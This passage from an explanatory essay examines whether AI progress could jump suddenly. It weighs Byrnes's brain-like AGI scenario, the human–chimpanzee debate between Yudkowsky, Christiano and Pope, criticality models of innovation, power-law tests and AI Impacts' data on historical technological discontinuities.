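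Byrnes argues that the research would go quickly at the end because most of the work would come earlier. LLMs imitate human text, which makes them useful early in their development. A brain-like system would have to build its own understanding, so by the time it could do anything that LLMs couldn't, it would already have nearly all its parts. Byrnes also challenges people who expect gradual progress to name an obstacle that would let the new method do impressive things but then hold it back through hundreds of person-years of further work, and he can't think of one.

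The cause in this story is small in that the idea is simple and takes few resources to use, but it is hard to find. Byrnes points out that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex without success, and he guesses that the discovery is still five to 25 years away.

Critics reply that a weaker version of the method would come first. Its developers would run an inefficient version in a large data centre or combine it with an LLM, rather than wait until it ran on a gaming chip. An expensive system would therefore be doing much of the work of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence cheaply. The critics also doubt that a method with a simple core would be quick to develop. A 30-page guide might explain the core of a modern LLM, but researchers took years to reach today's systems.

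A further objection is that natural selection generally keeps a change only if it is useful at the time, so the innovations behind the human brain must each have been useful when they appeared. If there were 20 of them, researchers who had found ten should already have something worth using. This isn't conclusive, because one innovation could provide most of the value. Researchers who copy the finished brain could also discover its parts in a different order from evolution, and the parts may then be of little use until the last is in place, as when rebuilding a modern steam engine piece by piece.

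Byrnes accepts that a weaker version will come first, but he expects at most 30 person-years of work to separate it from the finished one. He also thinks that adding LLM-style imitation would hinder a brain-like system's learning. Nobody has built such a system, so neither side's view has been tested directly.

Byrnes's later post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), collects three estimates of how quickly LLM training has become more efficient. They imply that the computing power needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. At those rates, a thousandfold reduction in computing power, or about ten halvings, would take five to seven years. The jump Byrnes describes would be larger than that, because he expects the new system to do far more than the LLMs of 2022 while using a thousandth of the computing power. Much of his case depends on LLMs falling short of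 superintelligence. He states this as a belief without arguing for it, and adds that events will probably settle the matter soon.

### The argument in four steps

Most of these arguments fit the same outline:

1. In a system near a threshold, the size of an effect doesn't track the size of its trigger.
2. AI development is a system with such a threshold.
3. It is near the threshold, or will be at some point.
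4. So a small advance may set off a jump.

*Why I Think Abrupt AI Takeoff*, a short online post, comes close to this form. It claims that machines' ability to generalize improves unevenly, so a small input sometimes brings a lot of progress, and that takeoff begins once machines generalize well enough. It concludes that a small input has a high chance of carrying AI over that threshold.

Part of the evidence in that post is "grokking", in which a neural network that has memorized its training examples appears to learn the general rule suddenly. A commenter replied that the change looks sudden because the original graphs have a logarithmic axis, and that it starts about 3% of the way through training. On a logarithmic axis running from one training step to a million, the first 3% of training takes up about three-quarters of the width, so the remaining 97% is compressed into about a quarter.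 The author thanked the commenter and promised to update the post.

The avalanche, the snowball and the chain reaction illustrate only step 1. They show that some systems turn small causes into large effects, and how. Someone can accept all the physics and still doubt that AI research has a comparable threshold. Fermi had separate evidence for his versions of steps 2 and 3, because his team measured neutron activity as the pile grew and calculated where the threshold lay. The writers discussed here offer no such measurement for AI.

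Step 3 is easy to defend if "at some point" has no time limit. A field that advances in small steps will cross any threshold it reaches with a small step. So if AI has such a threshold, a small input will almost certainly carry it over, but a forecaster can't infer from this when that will happen or how large or fast the effect will be. For example, after the Chicago pile crossed its threshold, its output grew slowly enough for Fermi's team to control it by hand.

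The word "may" in step 4 also covers a wide range of probabilities. Someone who gives step 2 a 50% chance of being true, and a 20% chance of reaching the threshold within ten years if it is, should give the combination a 10% chance. That risk could justify a lot of preparation, even though a jump would still be unlikely.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Most of the dispute is about step 2, and the usual evidence for that step is the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the two brains as similar in structure. Both have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and humans have no extra module for engineering. The main difference at that level is that the human brain is three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet humans can do things chimpanzees can't, such as travel to the moon.

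Size can't be the whole explanation if the lesson from human evolution is to carry over to AI. The If Anyone Builds It website notes that the language model GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and that an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion. That is about five fourfold increases in four years. If a fourfold increase always had the effect it had between apes and humans, AI would already have made that leap five times. So either size matters that much only near some particular value, which nobody knows for AI, or something else made the difference. AI Impacts adds that if extra hardware were a cheap way to make large gains, developers would already be using a lot of it by the time they approached human-level AI.

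Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for technological ability. If a carmaker cares only about speed, its cars will get faster year by year, but their noise may change abruptly from one model to the next. Similarly, evolution could gradually make animals better at surviving and reproducing while their capacity for technology changed suddenly. AI developers will aim for usefulness throughout, so he expects it to improve more smoothly. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* separates this argument into two claims: that human progress would have been less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for the ability to accumulate culture all along, and that people will keep selecting for whatever makes AI more capable.

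AI Impacts makes a similar objection. Evolution was selecting for the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially, and it isn't clear that humans are disproportionately better at this than earlier hominids. If they aren't, someone who aimed at human-like success could probably build a brain the size of a chimpanzee's with abilities similar to a human's but weaker. Such an intermediate design would make progress more gradual.

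Yudkowsky replied to Christiano in their 2021 exchange that evolution never selected humans for building nuclear power stations either. It selected them for chipping stone axes, making water pouches and outwitting each other, and the same brain turned out to be general enough for nuclear engineering. He also argued that because natural selection adds a few genes at a time to animals that are already successful, some small addition to an ape's brain must open up a huge range of new abilities at once. In his view, Christiano showed only that AI might develop differently, then assumed without further argument that it would develop smoothly.

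Yudkowsky also conceded that, since people are now aiming for generality, the path to it should look at least somewhat different from evolution's. GPT-3 could already handle a wide variety of problems, although he thought it shallower than a chimpanzee. That seems to support Christiano, at least for the route developers have taken so far, because language models became useful for many tasks long before they matched people at all of them. The human–chimpanzee gap is good evidence that a small change to a brain can have very wide effects, but much weaker evidence that AI developers will find such a change all at once, without building anything useful first.

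Another reply to the argument from evolution is that human progress sped up mostly because of culture. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, distinguishes what an animal learns in its lifetime from what its species inherits. He assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. In most species, he says, that learning is lost when the animal dies, but humans pass some of it on. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. Pope thinks that individual brains improved gradually, and that progress sped up sharply once people could build on what earlier generations had learned.

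Pope argues that human culture could draw on learning that had been going to waste in every generation, but that AI developers have no comparable store. Although they train each model from scratch, each new leading model uses far more computing power than the one before. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the latest, so recovering everything that went into them would help only a little.

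Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy and drew several replies. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls part of the essay misleading about evolutionary history, particularly the claim that everything other animals learn is lost when they die. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to his conclusion that forecasters shouldn't cite evolution at all. Its author thinks the same standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases, because the mechanism behind one case rarely carries over exactly to another.

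The criticism about animals matters because some animals learn from each other. Young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching their elders, so the difference between chimpanzees and humans is partly one of degree. But a difference of degree can create a threshold. Suppose each generation learns 100 new things and passes on a fixed fraction, r, of everything it knows. The population's stock of knowledge eventually settles at 100/(1 − r), the same formula as for a chain reaction with k below 1. Raising r from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the stock, from 5,000 to 10,000. A slightly better memory or clearer speech could greatly increase what a population knows, even though each individual has hardly changed.

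So Pope's explanation still has a threshold in human history, but places it in the passing on of knowledge rather than in the individual brain. That makes the threshold a poorer guide to AI, because language models learn from human writing from the start. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, since AI systems had some of both from early on, but they reply that some other ability could still be missing. Pope agrees that takeoff might be fast if AI systems came to do more AI research than people do, or if they gathered new data much faster than human scientists can. He expects neither to cause as sharp a change as human culture did.

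## Do models and records of invention show avalanches?

Arguments for a sudden leap in AI depend on technological progress having a threshold, and comparisons with snow and uranium can't show that one exists. Physicists and economists have looked for a threshold more directly. Some have built models in which one new technology sets off others, much as one grain sets off others in the sandpile. Others have searched records of patents, papers and online discussion for signs of avalanches.

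### Copying a neighbour's upgrade

Arenas, Díaz-Guilera and colleagues (1999), in *Self-organized criticality in evolutionary systems with local interaction*, place agents, such as firms, in a ring. Each agent has a technology level and works with the neighbour on either side. A higher level pays more, but a mismatch with a neighbour is costly. In their main example, the payoff from working with one neighbour is:

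payoff = own level − cost factor × (1 − e^(−gap))

The gap is the difference between the two levels. One cost factor applies to an agent that is ahead of its neighbour, and another to an agent that is behind. The behaviour of the ring depends only on the first factor minus the second, which can be called the lead penalty. The simulation repeats three steps:

1. One agent, chosen at random, upgrades its technology by a random amount between 0 and 1.
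2. Its neighbours each keep their own level or copy an adjacent agent's, whichever pays more.
3. The copying goes on until nobody wants to change, and then another agent upgrades.

The size of an avalanche is the number of agents whose level has changed.

Suppose everyone starts at the same level and one agent upgrades by Δ. The next agent along now has one neighbour at the new level and one at the old. Copying would earn it an extra Δ from each partnership, but would put it ahead of one neighbour instead of behind the other. It therefore copies if:

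lead penalty < 2Δ/(1 − e^(−Δ))

The right-hand side rises from 2 for a tiny upgrade to 3.16 for the largest possible one. The next agent faces the same choice, so an upgrade that spreads to one agent spreads all the way round. If the lead penalty is 2.5, an upgrade of 0.5 reaches every agent, but an upgrade of 0.4 doesn't spread at all.

When the lead penalty is above 3.16, no single upgrade can spread round a level ring. Avalanches still happen because Arenas and colleagues assume that an agent never drops below a level it reached by its own upgrade, so leads can accumulate. With a penalty of 4, an agent must be about 1.6 ahead before a neighbour in an otherwise level ring will copy it, which usually takes three or four upgrades. The last upgrade, which may be tiny, is the trigger, and the lead built up earlier is the precondition.

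| Lead penalty | Avalanches |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 | Every avalanche includes the whole ring |
| 2 to about 3.5 | Sizes vary; between 2 and 3, larger avalanches are the more common ones |
| About 3.5 to 30 | Sizes follow a power law, from single agents to very large groups |
| Above about 30 | Large avalanches become much rarer; at extreme penalties, each upgrade stays with one agent |

In this model, the average level can leap only when large avalanches are possible but uncommon, as they are in the power-law range. With a penalty of 2 or less, every upgrade lifts the whole ring by half a unit on average, so large avalanches produce fast but steady progress rather than jumps. In the power-law range, an avalanche that involves ten times as many agents produces about 16 times as much total progress, so the gain per agent is also larger.

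Even then, the highest technology level in the ring rises by at most one unit at a time. Only upgrades can raise it, because agents can only copy levels that a neighbour has already reached. The model therefore shows how a small improvement could set off a wave of adoption, but it doesn't show one invention leading to others, which is what most arguments about AI require.

The result also depends on which agents are connected. Arenas and colleagues note that if every agent dealt with every other, the only avalanches would be about as large as the whole system, and they would come whenever enough upgrades had accumulated. *Self-organized evolution in socio-economic environments*, a shorter paper by the same group, reports that the ring reaches its long-run rate of progress from any starting point. But the modeller still has to pick a lead penalty in the right range, whereas the sandpile has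 no such setting.

In *Nonequilibrium phase transition in a model for the propagation of innovations*, Llas, Gleiser and colleagues simplify the rule so that an agent copies any neighbour who is ahead by at least a fixed amount, C. Upgrades again range from 0 to 1. When C is below 1, nearly every agent could start an avalanche with a single upgrade. Just above 1, the share of agents who could do so drops abruptly, because one upgrade can create a lead of C only if the agent is already ahead of a neighbour. The upgrades are the same in both cases, so a forecaster would need to know C and how far agents are already ahead of their neighbours.

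### Goods that create and destroy one another

In the model of new products by Thurner and colleagues, inventions do lead to other inventions. Each good either exists or doesn't. A fixed table lists pairs of goods that together make a third possible, as the internet and the idea of an encyclopedia made Wikipedia possible. A second table lists pairs that drive a third good off the market. To update a good, the program looks at the pairs in which both goods exist, and counts how many favour the good and how many act against it. The good exists if the first number is larger, disappears if the second is larger, and stays as it was if they are equal.

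Goods also occasionally appear or vanish spontaneously. Thurner and colleagues simulated 100 goods, each with an average of ten creating pairs and 15 destroying pairs. With about one spontaneous change per time step, the economy rarely settled down. With one every 100 steps, long stable periods alternated with upheavals, and with one every 10,000 steps, the economy stopped changing.

During the stable periods, the average existing good had between one and two more creating pairs than destroying pairs, so it could lose one creating pair and survive. During the upheavals, this surplus fell towards zero. A good with no surplus disappears if it loses one creating pair, and its disappearance can break pairs that other goods depend on.

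To compare the model with a sandpile, Thurner and colleagues switched off the spontaneous changes and waited until a simulated economy of 1,000 goods had almost stopped changing. They then picked one good at random, created it if it was absent or removed it if it was present, and counted how many goods changed as a result. The change sometimes spread widely and sometimes not at all. Each trial began by changing a single good, so the difference in spread came from that good's position and the state of the goods connected to it.

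The sizes roughly followed a power law. Thurner and colleagues concluded from this that large events were "rather the rule than the exception", but their own figures don't support that. With the slopes they report for two versions of the model, raising the minimum size tenfold leaves between a sixth and a twentieth as many avalanches. Large avalanches are far more common than they would be under a bell curve, but most flips still have small effects.

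In *Towards a physics of evolution*, Hanel, Kauffman and Thurner use a related model to study when new goods keep leading to more. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of goods. Ten goods form 45 pairs, while 20 form 190. Each new good is therefore more productive when there are already many others, and above a threshold number of goods, new ones keep leading to more.

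Suppose each possible good has five creating pairs, and nothing destroys goods. According to their round-by-round equation, an economy that starts with 5% of all possible goods stalls at about 8%. One that starts with 6% invents 1.7% of all possible goods in the first round and only 0.5% in the seventh, but then invention speeds up until few goods remain to be invented. An observer who saw only the falling rate in the first several rounds might have expected both economies to stall.

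The model also has a threshold for collapse. A good stays in production as long as one of its creating pairs is intact, so an economy with many goods can absorb some losses. But if enough goods disappear at once, most of the others disappear too.

The models of Thurner and of Hanel show that a system of inventions could have a threshold, but not that the real one does, because their tables of pairs are random. Thurner and colleagues say that measuring the real tables would take an enormous effort, so they compared their model's output with economic records instead. The model's slope for changes in production (−2.6) was close to that of British GDP (−2.8), but its slope for destruction (−2.8) was far from that of American business failures (−1.8).

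### Bursts of activity on a mathematics site

Tadić, Mitrović Dankulov and Melnik (2017), in *The mechanisms of self-organised criticality in social processes of knowledge creation*, looked for avalanches on a mathematics question-and-answer website. They counted the activity in each ten-minute interval and defined an avalanche as all activity between one quiet interval and the next. The frequency of long avalanches fell with the square of their duration, so one lasting twice as long was about a quarter as common. Avalanche sizes also varied over several orders of magnitude. They concluded that the site might have organized itself into a critical state.

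Tadić and colleagues' definition of an avalanche doesn't require one post to prompt the next. If many people happened to visit on the same evening and asked unrelated questions, their posts would count as one large avalanche. Posts also outnumbered innovations, with about 32 actions on the site for each innovation. The team counted an innovation whenever a combination of subject tags appeared for the first time.

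Tadić and colleagues also simulated the site, and one variant makes it doubtful that the avalanches reflect the growth of knowledge. In the main version, simulated users could respond only to questions that matched their expertise. In the variant, users responded at random, regardless of expertise, yet the distribution of avalanche sizes was still close to the real one. The sizes may therefore depend mostly on when people arrive and how often they post. Tadić and colleagues attribute the clustering of activity mainly to social dynamics, and find that expertise affects the finer details.

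### Testing for a power law

A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. Other distributions can look almost straight on the same graph, but researchers used to accept a power law if a line drawn through the points looked like a good fit.

Inventions can differ enormously in value without any avalanche. Suppose an invention's value depends on ten independent factors, such as timing and market size, each of which either doubles or halves it. The most valuable inventions are then worth 1,024 times the typical one. About 17% are worth at least 16 times the typical value, 5.5% at least 64 times, 1.1% at least 256 times and 0.1% 1,024 times. Under a power law, each fourfold increase in value would make inventions rarer by the same factor. Here, they become about three times rarer at the first step, five times at the second and 11 times at the third. But a sample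 of 200 inventions would include only about two worth at least 256 times the typical value, so this pattern would be hard to distinguish from a power law.

With many factors instead of ten, the result is close to a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. The upper part of such a distribution can easily look like a power law. *Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs* (2018) fitted a power law to the upper part of a log-normal curve for citations, and the fit looked reasonable until the last 20 points, which fell away from the line.

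In 2009, Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman published a stricter method. A power law usually holds only above some minimum size, so the researcher first estimates that minimum and then the slope. The researcher then checks whether the data depart from the fitted curve by more than chance would explain, and finally compares the power law with alternatives such as the log-normal. According to *Power-law distributions, the h-index, and Google Scholar (GS) citations* (2014), Clauset and his colleagues found many data sets that were compatible with a power law but often just as compatible with another distribution.

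Later studies applied this method to science and invention:

- **Citations of scientific papers.** *Power laws in citation distributions* (2014) covers papers published between 1998 and 2002. The tests rejected a power law in about half of all scientific fields. In the others it was plausible, but usually not significantly better than the alternatives, and in most fields it described fewer than 1% of the papers.
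- **Patents per firm.** *Power Law Distributions of Patents as Indicators of Innovation* (2012) reports a generally good fit across 22 countries, with a poor fit in some. This concerns how many patents each firm applies for, which is not the same as how important each invention is.

Citations are a common but rough measure of a patent's importance. *Topology and Evolution of Technology Innovation Networks* finds that citations of US patents do not follow a simple power law, although the most-cited patents come close to one. It explains this pattern by two tendencies: patents that already have many citations attract more, and old patents gradually stop attracting them. Neither tendency requires the system to be near a threshold.

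### Why a power law would not be enough

Even an exact power law can arise without avalanches. In a hypothetical market, every product's sales double each year, and half of the remaining products leave each year. After ten years, about one in a thousand products is left, with about a thousand times its original sales. If size is measured by final sales, the number of products of at least a given size halves each time that size doubles, which is a power law. Yet no product has affected any other, and the market has no threshold.

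Combining many unrelated processes can also produce very uneven results. Santoro, Petri and Tria (2025), in *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties*, recorded when each word, song or user first appeared in a long sequence, such as the text of Wikipedia. Runs of consecutive novelties were short, while the gaps between novelties varied enormously. The gaps within a single Wikipedia page matched a simple model in which each novelty makes further novelties possible. Across Wikipedia as a whole, very long gaps were more common than the same model predicted when fitted to the whole text. Santoro and colleagues reproduced the long gaps by simulating thousands of pages separately and joining the results, so combining pages was enough to produce them without a single process that spanned them all.

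Self-organized criticality is also a claim about how a system reaches and stays in its critical state, which researchers can't learn from the sizes of events. *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process* (2026) makes this distinction and says that self-organization requires a restoring tendency. The sandpile has one, because a fuller grid loses more grains over the edge. To show that invention has one too, researchers would have to identify what builds up between large bursts of progress, measure it, which a list of patents and their citations doesn't do, and check that it falls after a burst and then recovers.

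*Social Physics* (2026) describes how this field has generally moved from fitting distributions to comparing mechanisms. It also cites trade evidence for creative destruction, the process by which new goods displace old ones. Thurner's model includes this process, but an economy can have it without being near a threshold.

### Do advances follow one another?

The timing of advances offers a more direct test, because an avalanche of inventions should make further advances more likely soon after the first. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used about 1.74 million records of electronic components to track the performance of the best products on sale. For 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they looked for years in which the leading performance improved by more than about 26%. Such advances mostly came alone, with 77.8%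 of the episodes lasting only one year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79.3% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale.

Progress in these components was therefore uneven, but the figures show no sign of long chains of advances within one capability, though they don't rule out shorter ones. If advances came independently, with a 22% chance each year, about 78% of episodes would also last one year. In an avalanche, an advance would be more likely just after another one than at other times. The second figure is also less striking than it looks, because M'Hamdi and Jeong chose periods that began with a large gain. Neither figure measures whether an advance in one component sets off advances in another.

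M'Hamdi and Jeong also tested whether data on the wider market helped predict advances. They forecast advances in 204 capabilities from the past record of the best products, then added 20 measures of the other products on sale and the competition between manufacturers. The added measures didn't improve the forecasts. The catalogues contained no data on how much buyers would pay for better performance or what switching would cost them, so there may be a useful warning sign that these records don't capture.

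## Does the argument prove too much?

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also establish something known to be false. Critics say this about arguments that compare AI progress to an avalanche, a snowball or a chain reaction. Every field of technology steadily produces small improvements. If a small improvement could set off a sudden jump by itself, most fields would jump often, and the critics say they don't.

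A defender can answer that small improvements set off jumps only when the preconditions are in place, as when a slab of snow already lies over a weak layer. This answer avoids the false prediction, but it makes the forecast depend entirely on the preconditions. Small improvements reach fields that are ready for a jump and fields that aren't, so knowing that a trigger can be small doesn't tell anyone where or when to expect a jump. The argument therefore either predicts jumps that don't happen or predicts nothing about AI until someone adds evidence about AI's preconditions.

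### Reasons that apply to almost everything

AI Impacts says that several arguments for a leap in AI prove too much. One is that software is cheap to copy, so the first human-level AI could soon become a huge number of AIs. But nearly every product costs much less to reproduce than to develop, and if this caused jumps, "we would see them everywhere". Another argument is that AI could help to improve AI, in a feedback loop. But feedback loops are also common, and very few run fast enough for long enough to dominate anything.

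A third argument is based on the uneven abilities of new systems. By the time a self-driving car is good enough at everything to replace a human driver, it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when such cars become common. The same should happen whenever one kind of system replaces another, and such replacements aren't rare either.

How common a feature is limits how much this kind of reply can show. If a fraction f of all technologies share a feature, learning that AI has it can multiply the probability of a jump by at most 1/f. Suppose that 5% of technologies jump and half of all technologies involve a feedback loop. Even if every technology that jumped had a feedback loop, only 10% of the technologies with feedback loops would have jumped. A feature found in only one technology in 20 could, at the extreme, raise the probability from 5% to 100%.

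So a common feature can't support a confident forecast, even if the story behind it seems natural. This reply doesn't work against forecasts based on a rare feature, and it is weaker against those based on a rare combination of common features. AI might be unusual in being easy to copy, able to improve itself and useful in almost every industry, all at once.

### How often technologies jump

The charge also depends on the factual claim that jumps are rare. In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, a 2021 interview with Filan, Grace described a natural way to check a claim that AI will probably see a huge jump. The first step is to find out whether things in general see huge jumps, and the second is to ask whether AI differs from them in some way that makes jumps more likely.

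AI Impacts has done the first part on a large scale. Its researchers looked for technologies that might have jumped, and offered a bounty for suggestions. They then chose measures with historical data they could find, which gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of more than ten years' progress, and 15 had at least one of more than a hundred years. The researchers found 88 jumps in total, 39 of them larger than a hundred years.

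Many of these were doubtful, because the earlier trend was too sparse or irregular to show what should have come next. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, judged that only 20 of the 88 jumps lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Of those 20, 14 exceeded a hundred years. The 14 came from ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the SS Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun (a German long-range gun of the First World War), the first intercontinental missile, nuclear weapons and a high-temperature superconductor.

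On average, a trend had about one clear jump of a hundred years or more per thousand years, so the chance of one in any given 50 years is about 5%. Grace also reports that these jumps supplied 14% of all the progress in the trends. Rare jumps can supply that much of the progress if they are large. Suppose a technology gains one unit a year for 860 years, plus an extra 140 units on one day in the middle. The chance of a jump in any one year is only about 0.1%, but the jump supplies 14% of the total gain of 1,000 units.

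For AI, the share of progress is often the more useful figure, because the question of whether AI will jump past human level is about a level of ability, not a year. In the example, a level picked at random has a 14% chance of falling inside the jump.

Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers searched for trends that might contain jumps. AI Impacts describes its results as a loose upper bound. Poor records could bias the figures downward, though, because a real jump counts as clear only if good data precede it. For example, the price of books fell sharply after the invention of the printing press, but it seems to have fallen about as sharply not long before, when paper replaced parchment. The record was so short and uncertain that Grace couldn't conclude much from it.

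The critics' factual claim therefore holds in a weaker form. AI Impacts called the base rate "extremely low" when it had verified about five cases. After the larger study, Grace wrote that jumps, including large ones, were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed, but her team later came across many jumps where it wasn't particularly looking.

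### Jumps in things that matter less

The jumps were also concentrated in certain kinds of measure. AI Impacts separates "features" from measures of performance. Features, such as the size of a ship, are good to have but aren't the main point of a technology. Measures of performance, such as the amount of cotton one person can clean in a day, come close to its purpose.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Jumps over 10 years | Of these, over 100 years |
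|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products, such as ship size | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Some of the clearest jumps did little for the people who paid for them. The Paris Gun could fire a shell about 25 miles up, while the previous record Grace knows of was about one mile. But it was inaccurate and carried a small payload, and it seems to have been meant to frighten Parisians. The Great Eastern never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. The first transatlantic cable put the speed of short messages some 2,000 years ahead of its trend, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

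Six measures of performance is a small sample. The count for product features is also inflated, because 17 of the 73 jumps come from two measures of Royal Navy ships and disappear if we treat the earlier trend as a hyperbola. Still, we would expect this pattern if people work hardest on what they most want, and it suggests that forecasters should expect fewer jumps in the general usefulness of AI than in scores on narrow tests.

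Another pattern gives less support to the expectation of gradual progress. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those 15, a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace warns that this is a quick observation and needs checking. If it holds up, people who have just seen a jump should expect further fast progress rather than a return to the old pace.

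### A survey of fifty technologies

The AI Impacts study can't show how common jumps are among technologies in general because of the way it chose its trends. An independent survey tried to find out. It came up in the comments on a 2021 discussion that Christiano, Ngo and colleagues published as a transcript. In that discussion, Rohin Shah used 5% as a starting estimate of the chance of an abrupt, high-impact advance, supposing that one technology in 20 had made one. A reader objected that the real rate was much higher.

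The reader had taken 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and concluded that 19 had jumped at some point, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the 50 technologies (24%) had a definite or possible jump that was "big", including aviation, printing, aluminium and radio.

That is well above Shah's 5% but below the comparable figure from AI Impacts, which found a clear hundred-year jump in 32% of its trends. The survey's author guessed that only a third of the 12 big jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would lower the rate to 8%. A researcher from AI Impacts found eight areas that both lists covered. AI Impacts had found jumps in three of them, all large and clear, so the guess of a third looks reasonable, though eight cases are very few.

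The studies have opposite weaknesses. AI Impacts started from promising candidates but required numbers to confirm a jump. The survey started from a list that nobody had compiled with jumps in mind, but its verdicts are one person's impressions, often without a stated measure, and some are easy to dispute. The survey counted the petroleum industry because it took off around 1850. Shah replied that people will suddenly use much more of any product that overtakes its rivals, and that the relevant question is whether something like the ability to heat a home improved suddenly. The survey also listed the MOSFET, the kind of transistor that made modern chips possible, as a possible big jump. Commenters answered that it was at first slower and less reliable than older transistors, and that computing power per dollar kept growing at about the same rate when it appeared.

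The width of each category also matters, because a wide category such as "robotics" covers many technologies and so offers many chances to find a jump. If a field has 20 separate measures and each has a 2% chance of a jump, the chance of at least one is 33%. The survey checked for this effect by dividing its list into broad and narrow categories. Big jumps turned up in 24% of each group, but medium-sized ones were more common in the broad group.

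Shah's main reply was that the survey covered jumps at any time in a field's history, whereas the dispute is about a jump at roughly the point where AI reaches human level. The chance could easily be 24% for the first and 5% for the second.

In AI Impacts' data, trends with at least one clear hundred-year jump made 38% of their progress in such jumps. If the same were true of technologies in general, a 24% chance of a big jump somewhere would mean about a 9% chance that any particular level of ability falls inside one, and an 8% chance would mean about 3%. AI Impacts' own trends give 14%, so the base rate is somewhere between 3% and 14%. This range is only a rough guide because it mixes different definitions, but it suggests that a jump across human level would be unusual, though still likely enough that a forecaster couldn't ignore it.

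### Why crowded fields might jump less

In a discussion he published with colleagues, Christiano explains the low rate with two observations. Making something valuable generally takes a lot of work, and the more valuable it would be, the more people work on it. In a field where many people have already searched, they have probably found anything that is both hugely valuable and easy to make. He regards the Wright brothers' aeroplane as typical of the exceptions. Few people were trying to build one, because an aeroplane had to become much better before it was worth much.

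Suppose an idea that needs few resources would bring 20 units of progress, and each team of researchers has a 2% chance of finding it in any year. A single team would need 50 years on average. If 100 teams are looking, the chance that at least one finds it within a year is 87%, so the idea is unlikely to remain undiscovered for long. Having more teams also makes the jump smaller, measured in years of ordinary progress. Twenty units equal 20 years of progress in a small field that gains one unit a year, but only two years in a busy field that gains ten.

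The essay *Why AI may not foom* ("foom" is slang for explosive self-improvement) gives another reason why small ideas rarely have large effects. When a product has many parts, the gain from improving one part is limited by the others. For example, if a programmer spends 5% of the working day searching through code, a perfect search tool would make that programmer only about 5% faster, because everything else takes as long as before.

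The historical evidence fits Christiano's explanation. Features jumped more than performance, as we would expect if people put less effort into features. But this isn't a direct test, because AI Impacts didn't measure effort. Grace lists the effect of effort on jumps as an open question.

Yudkowsky agreed that valuable things often take a lot of work. He denied that this implies gradual progress, because a lot of work may mean 20 people or 200, and research teams often gain little from growing beyond about 50. To reach that conclusion, Christiano also has to show that several companies would spend billions of dollars first, and that their earlier systems would already provide much of the benefit.

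A reader of the two men's earlier conversation raised a different objection, that whether a field is "crowded" depends on how broadly it is defined. When the Wright brothers started, fairly few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but more were working on flight in general, which included balloons and airships. If a small group built a vastly superior AI by an obscure method, a believer in the theory could say that AI was crowded but the obscure method wasn't, so the theory would fit any outcome. Byrnes's scenario, in which researchers crowd into language models and overlook a brain-like method, is such a case.

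Christiano answered that his claim was about broad goals. An unfamiliar technology rarely overtakes everything else at a task people care a lot about, even if the task is as general as making money. A new approach usually starts out worse than the old one. In important fields, investors notice it and spend heavily on it before it takes the lead, so outsiders can see it catching up.

This answer is fair if the forecaster defines the field in advance, by what people want done rather than how they do it. AI is crowded by that standard, so a sudden leap there would count against the theory. But having many searchers only makes it less likely that a cheap and powerful method remains undiscovered; it doesn't rule one out. Christiano himself gave a probability of about 30% to a fast takeoff, in which the world economy doubles in one year before it has ever doubled in four, and 10% to 20% to something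 like the more extreme future that Yudkowsky expects.

### What the nuclear pile leaves out

*Why AI may not foom* argues that even if AI research did behave like a pile with k above 1, a forecaster would still not know how fast anything would happen. The comparison with neutrons gives no estimate of how long one improvement to an AI would take to produce another.

The missing number matters a great deal, because for k above 1:

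doubling time = generation time × ln 2 ÷ ln k

With k at 1.1, activity doubles about every 7.3 generations. If a generation of AI improvements takes a day, the doubling takes about a week. If a generation takes six months, because researchers have to train a new model each time, the doubling takes more than three and a half years. The same k could therefore describe an emergency or an ordinary business cycle, depending on how long a generation lasts.

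The essay also questions whether thinking works like a neutron chain reaction, which either dies out or explodes. An AI that ran out of quick insights could still make progress through slower, more exhaustive search. The essay favors a model of steady exponential growth, like money in a bank account. If an AI had the combined ability of all the world's AI researchers, it should improve AI at the rate they do. If they took 80 years to build it at a constant pace, the AI would start by improving at 1/80 of its level per year and would double its ability in a little over 50 years.

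That calculation errs in the other direction because it holds the AI's hardware fixed, although the essay says that an AI with four times the hardware would be about four times as smart and might earn the money to buy more. It also assumes, following Hanson, that few deep insights into AI remain to be found. But the essay makes its point about analogies well. A savings account and a uranium pile both feed their output back into their input, so someone who knows only that AI research does the same can't tell which of the two it will resemble.

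### A claim about what is possible

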